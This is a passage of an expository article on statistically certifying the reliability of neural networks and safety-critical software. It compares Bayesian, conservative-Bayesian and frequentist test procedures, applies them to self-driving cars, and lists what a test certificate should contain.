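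Good records can also reduce the testing required. Waller and Martz (1977), in *A Bayesian Zero-Failure (BAZE) Reliability Demonstration Testing Procedure*, designed a test for parts of nuclear safety systems, with priors that could draw on failure data from existing reactors. An engineer sets the prior by choosing two failure rates, with a 5% chance that the true rate is below the lower one and a 5% chance that it is above the higher one. In one example, the rates are one failure in ten million hours and one in 100,000 hours. The engineer then needs about 2.4 million hours without a failure to be 95% sure that the true rate is at most one in a million hours, whereas the classical test requires 3 million hours.

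The manufacturer and the buyer may not share a prior, so Wilson and Farrow use two. They choose the sample size using the manufacturer's own prior, because the manufacturer bears the cost of a failed test, and judge the result using a more sceptical one.

### The worst prior that fits the evidence

An assessor can rarely justify a whole distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very low target ε. The method then finds the lowest posterior probability that any prior consistent with this statement could give. If p is the failure rate to rule out and all n inputs are safe, the answer is

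θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The worst prior puts all of the probability θ at ε and the rest just above p, where bad models are most likely to pass. The table applies the formula to a limit of 5% and a target of 0.1%.

| Probability before the test that the failure rate is at most 0.1% | Least probability of meeting the 5% limit after 59 safe inputs | Safe inputs needed for 95% |
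|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 103 |
| 50% | 95% | 59 |
| 90% | 99.4% | 15 |

So the common reading of "95% confidence" is safe for someone who already thought it as likely as not that the model was excellent.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to fatal accidents with self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical test needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show at 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. No distance would justify a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer, because the assessor has not ruled out that it is exactly 100 times safer.

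The same study considers a new version of the car. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles and the new one is certainly no worse, the new one needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. A small doubt about an update therefore makes the earlier evidence much less useful. Retraining a network can raise such doubt because it can change the network's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

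For neural networks, Zhao, Banks and colleagues propose basing the starting probability on evidence from development, such as formal verification of how the network responds to small changes in its input (*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). They leave open how to turn much of this evidence into numbers. This is the method's weak point because, as the table shows, the answer depends strongly on θ.

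Being cautious about the prior can require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that must be 99% likely to handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a uniform prior, it has to complete 4,602 tasks without a failure. When they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and left the rest of the prior unspecified, the requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 tasks.

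Littlewood and Wright published a result in 1997 about testing software after a repair. If the software fails and the tester fixes the fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to discard the earlier run and start again, even though starting again seems strict. With this approach and the uniform prior, the tester needs 9,229 tasks in all.

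A single failure can permanently destroy an assessor's confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a program that monitors a self-driving car and decides when to intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the assessor has set a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each kind of failure, the worst prior may give a good monitor no chance of intervening needlessly. One needless intervention would then rule out every good monitor, and no amount of later success could restore confidence. If the records don't specify the kind of failure, the calculation gives a more favourable answer, so vague records can make the software look safer even in an analysis meant to be cautious.

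If the tests may be correlated, a long run without failures might mean that the system is reliable, or that every test is in effect the same one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, in the worst case, further tests without failures can eventually reduce confidence in the limit on the system's failure probability. This cannot happen if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults. That is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system but hardly for a large neural network.

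### Error rates without a prior

Frequentists reply that a regulator can control its error rate without accepting anyone's prior. Berger points out that Neyman was concerned with using a method on many different real problems, not with imaginary repetitions of the same problem. If a program's intervals have an average stated confidence of 90% but only 70% of them contain the truth, something is wrong with the program. Berger argues that Bayesians should accept this standard too.

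Confidence bounds meet the standard if the tester reports all of them. Suppose the tester publishes an upper bound on the failure rate of each of the 1,000 models, including those that failed the test. The bound for a model with a 6% failure rate is too low only when all 59 inputs are safe, so about 23 of the 1,000 bounds are wrong, well within the promised 5%. But a buyer who looks only at the certified models sees all 23 errors among 117 results. Berger similarly finds that confidence intervals meet his standard, but that the error rate of a hypothesis test, which is calculated on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, does not.

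A regulator who sees every test can still calculate an upper bound on the share of false certificates. On average, at most 50 of 1,000 tests produce a false certificate. If 117 models pass, at most about 43% of the certificates are false, and if 500 pass, at most 10%. These bounds are cruder than the Bayesian figures, but calculating them requires only the pass rate.

Bayesian probabilities also have a long-run meaning. As *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026) notes, they are correct on average over cases drawn from the assumed prior. The 80% chance that a certified model is good was correct because the batch actually contained 100 good models. A regulator with years of test results can estimate the mix of good and bad models, but the buyer of one model from a new developer usually can't and is better off with the worst-case calculation.

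### What to put in a certificate

Whichever reading people prefer, they need the same facts to check a certificate. The table gives an example for the delivery robot.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Braking network, version 3, with a digital fingerprint of its weights |
| Property | Braking force of at least 0.8 |
| Population | Even sampling over distances of 1 to 2 m and speeds of 1 to 1.5 m/s |
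| Covered fraction R | 95% |
| Permitted error δ | 5% in all, of which 0.625% is for this test |
| Sample size n and result | 99 inputs, no failures |
| Number of tests and attempts | One box; third attempt, after versions 1 and 2 failed tests of 72 and 86 inputs |
| Freshness | The tester drew the inputs after receiving the final weights |

The value of 0.95⁹⁹ is 0.623%, just within the share of δ for a third attempt. Without the row on attempts, a reader would mistake the same result for 99.4% confidence from a single test.

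The population is easy to leave vague. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that developers of self-driving cars usually specify the conditions in which a car may drive, but not how often each condition occurs. Without those frequencies, a failure rate has no definite meaning. Zhao and colleagues also criticize the lack of a clear rule for when to stop testing.

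A developer who knows the random seed in advance can generate the test inputs and train on them. To keep the inputs fresh, the tester should choose the seed after receiving the weights, then publish it so that others can repeat the test.

The number of attempts is the hardest item to verify, because a developer can leave out a failed test without changing anything else in the certificate. An independent body could register each test before it starts and publish every result.
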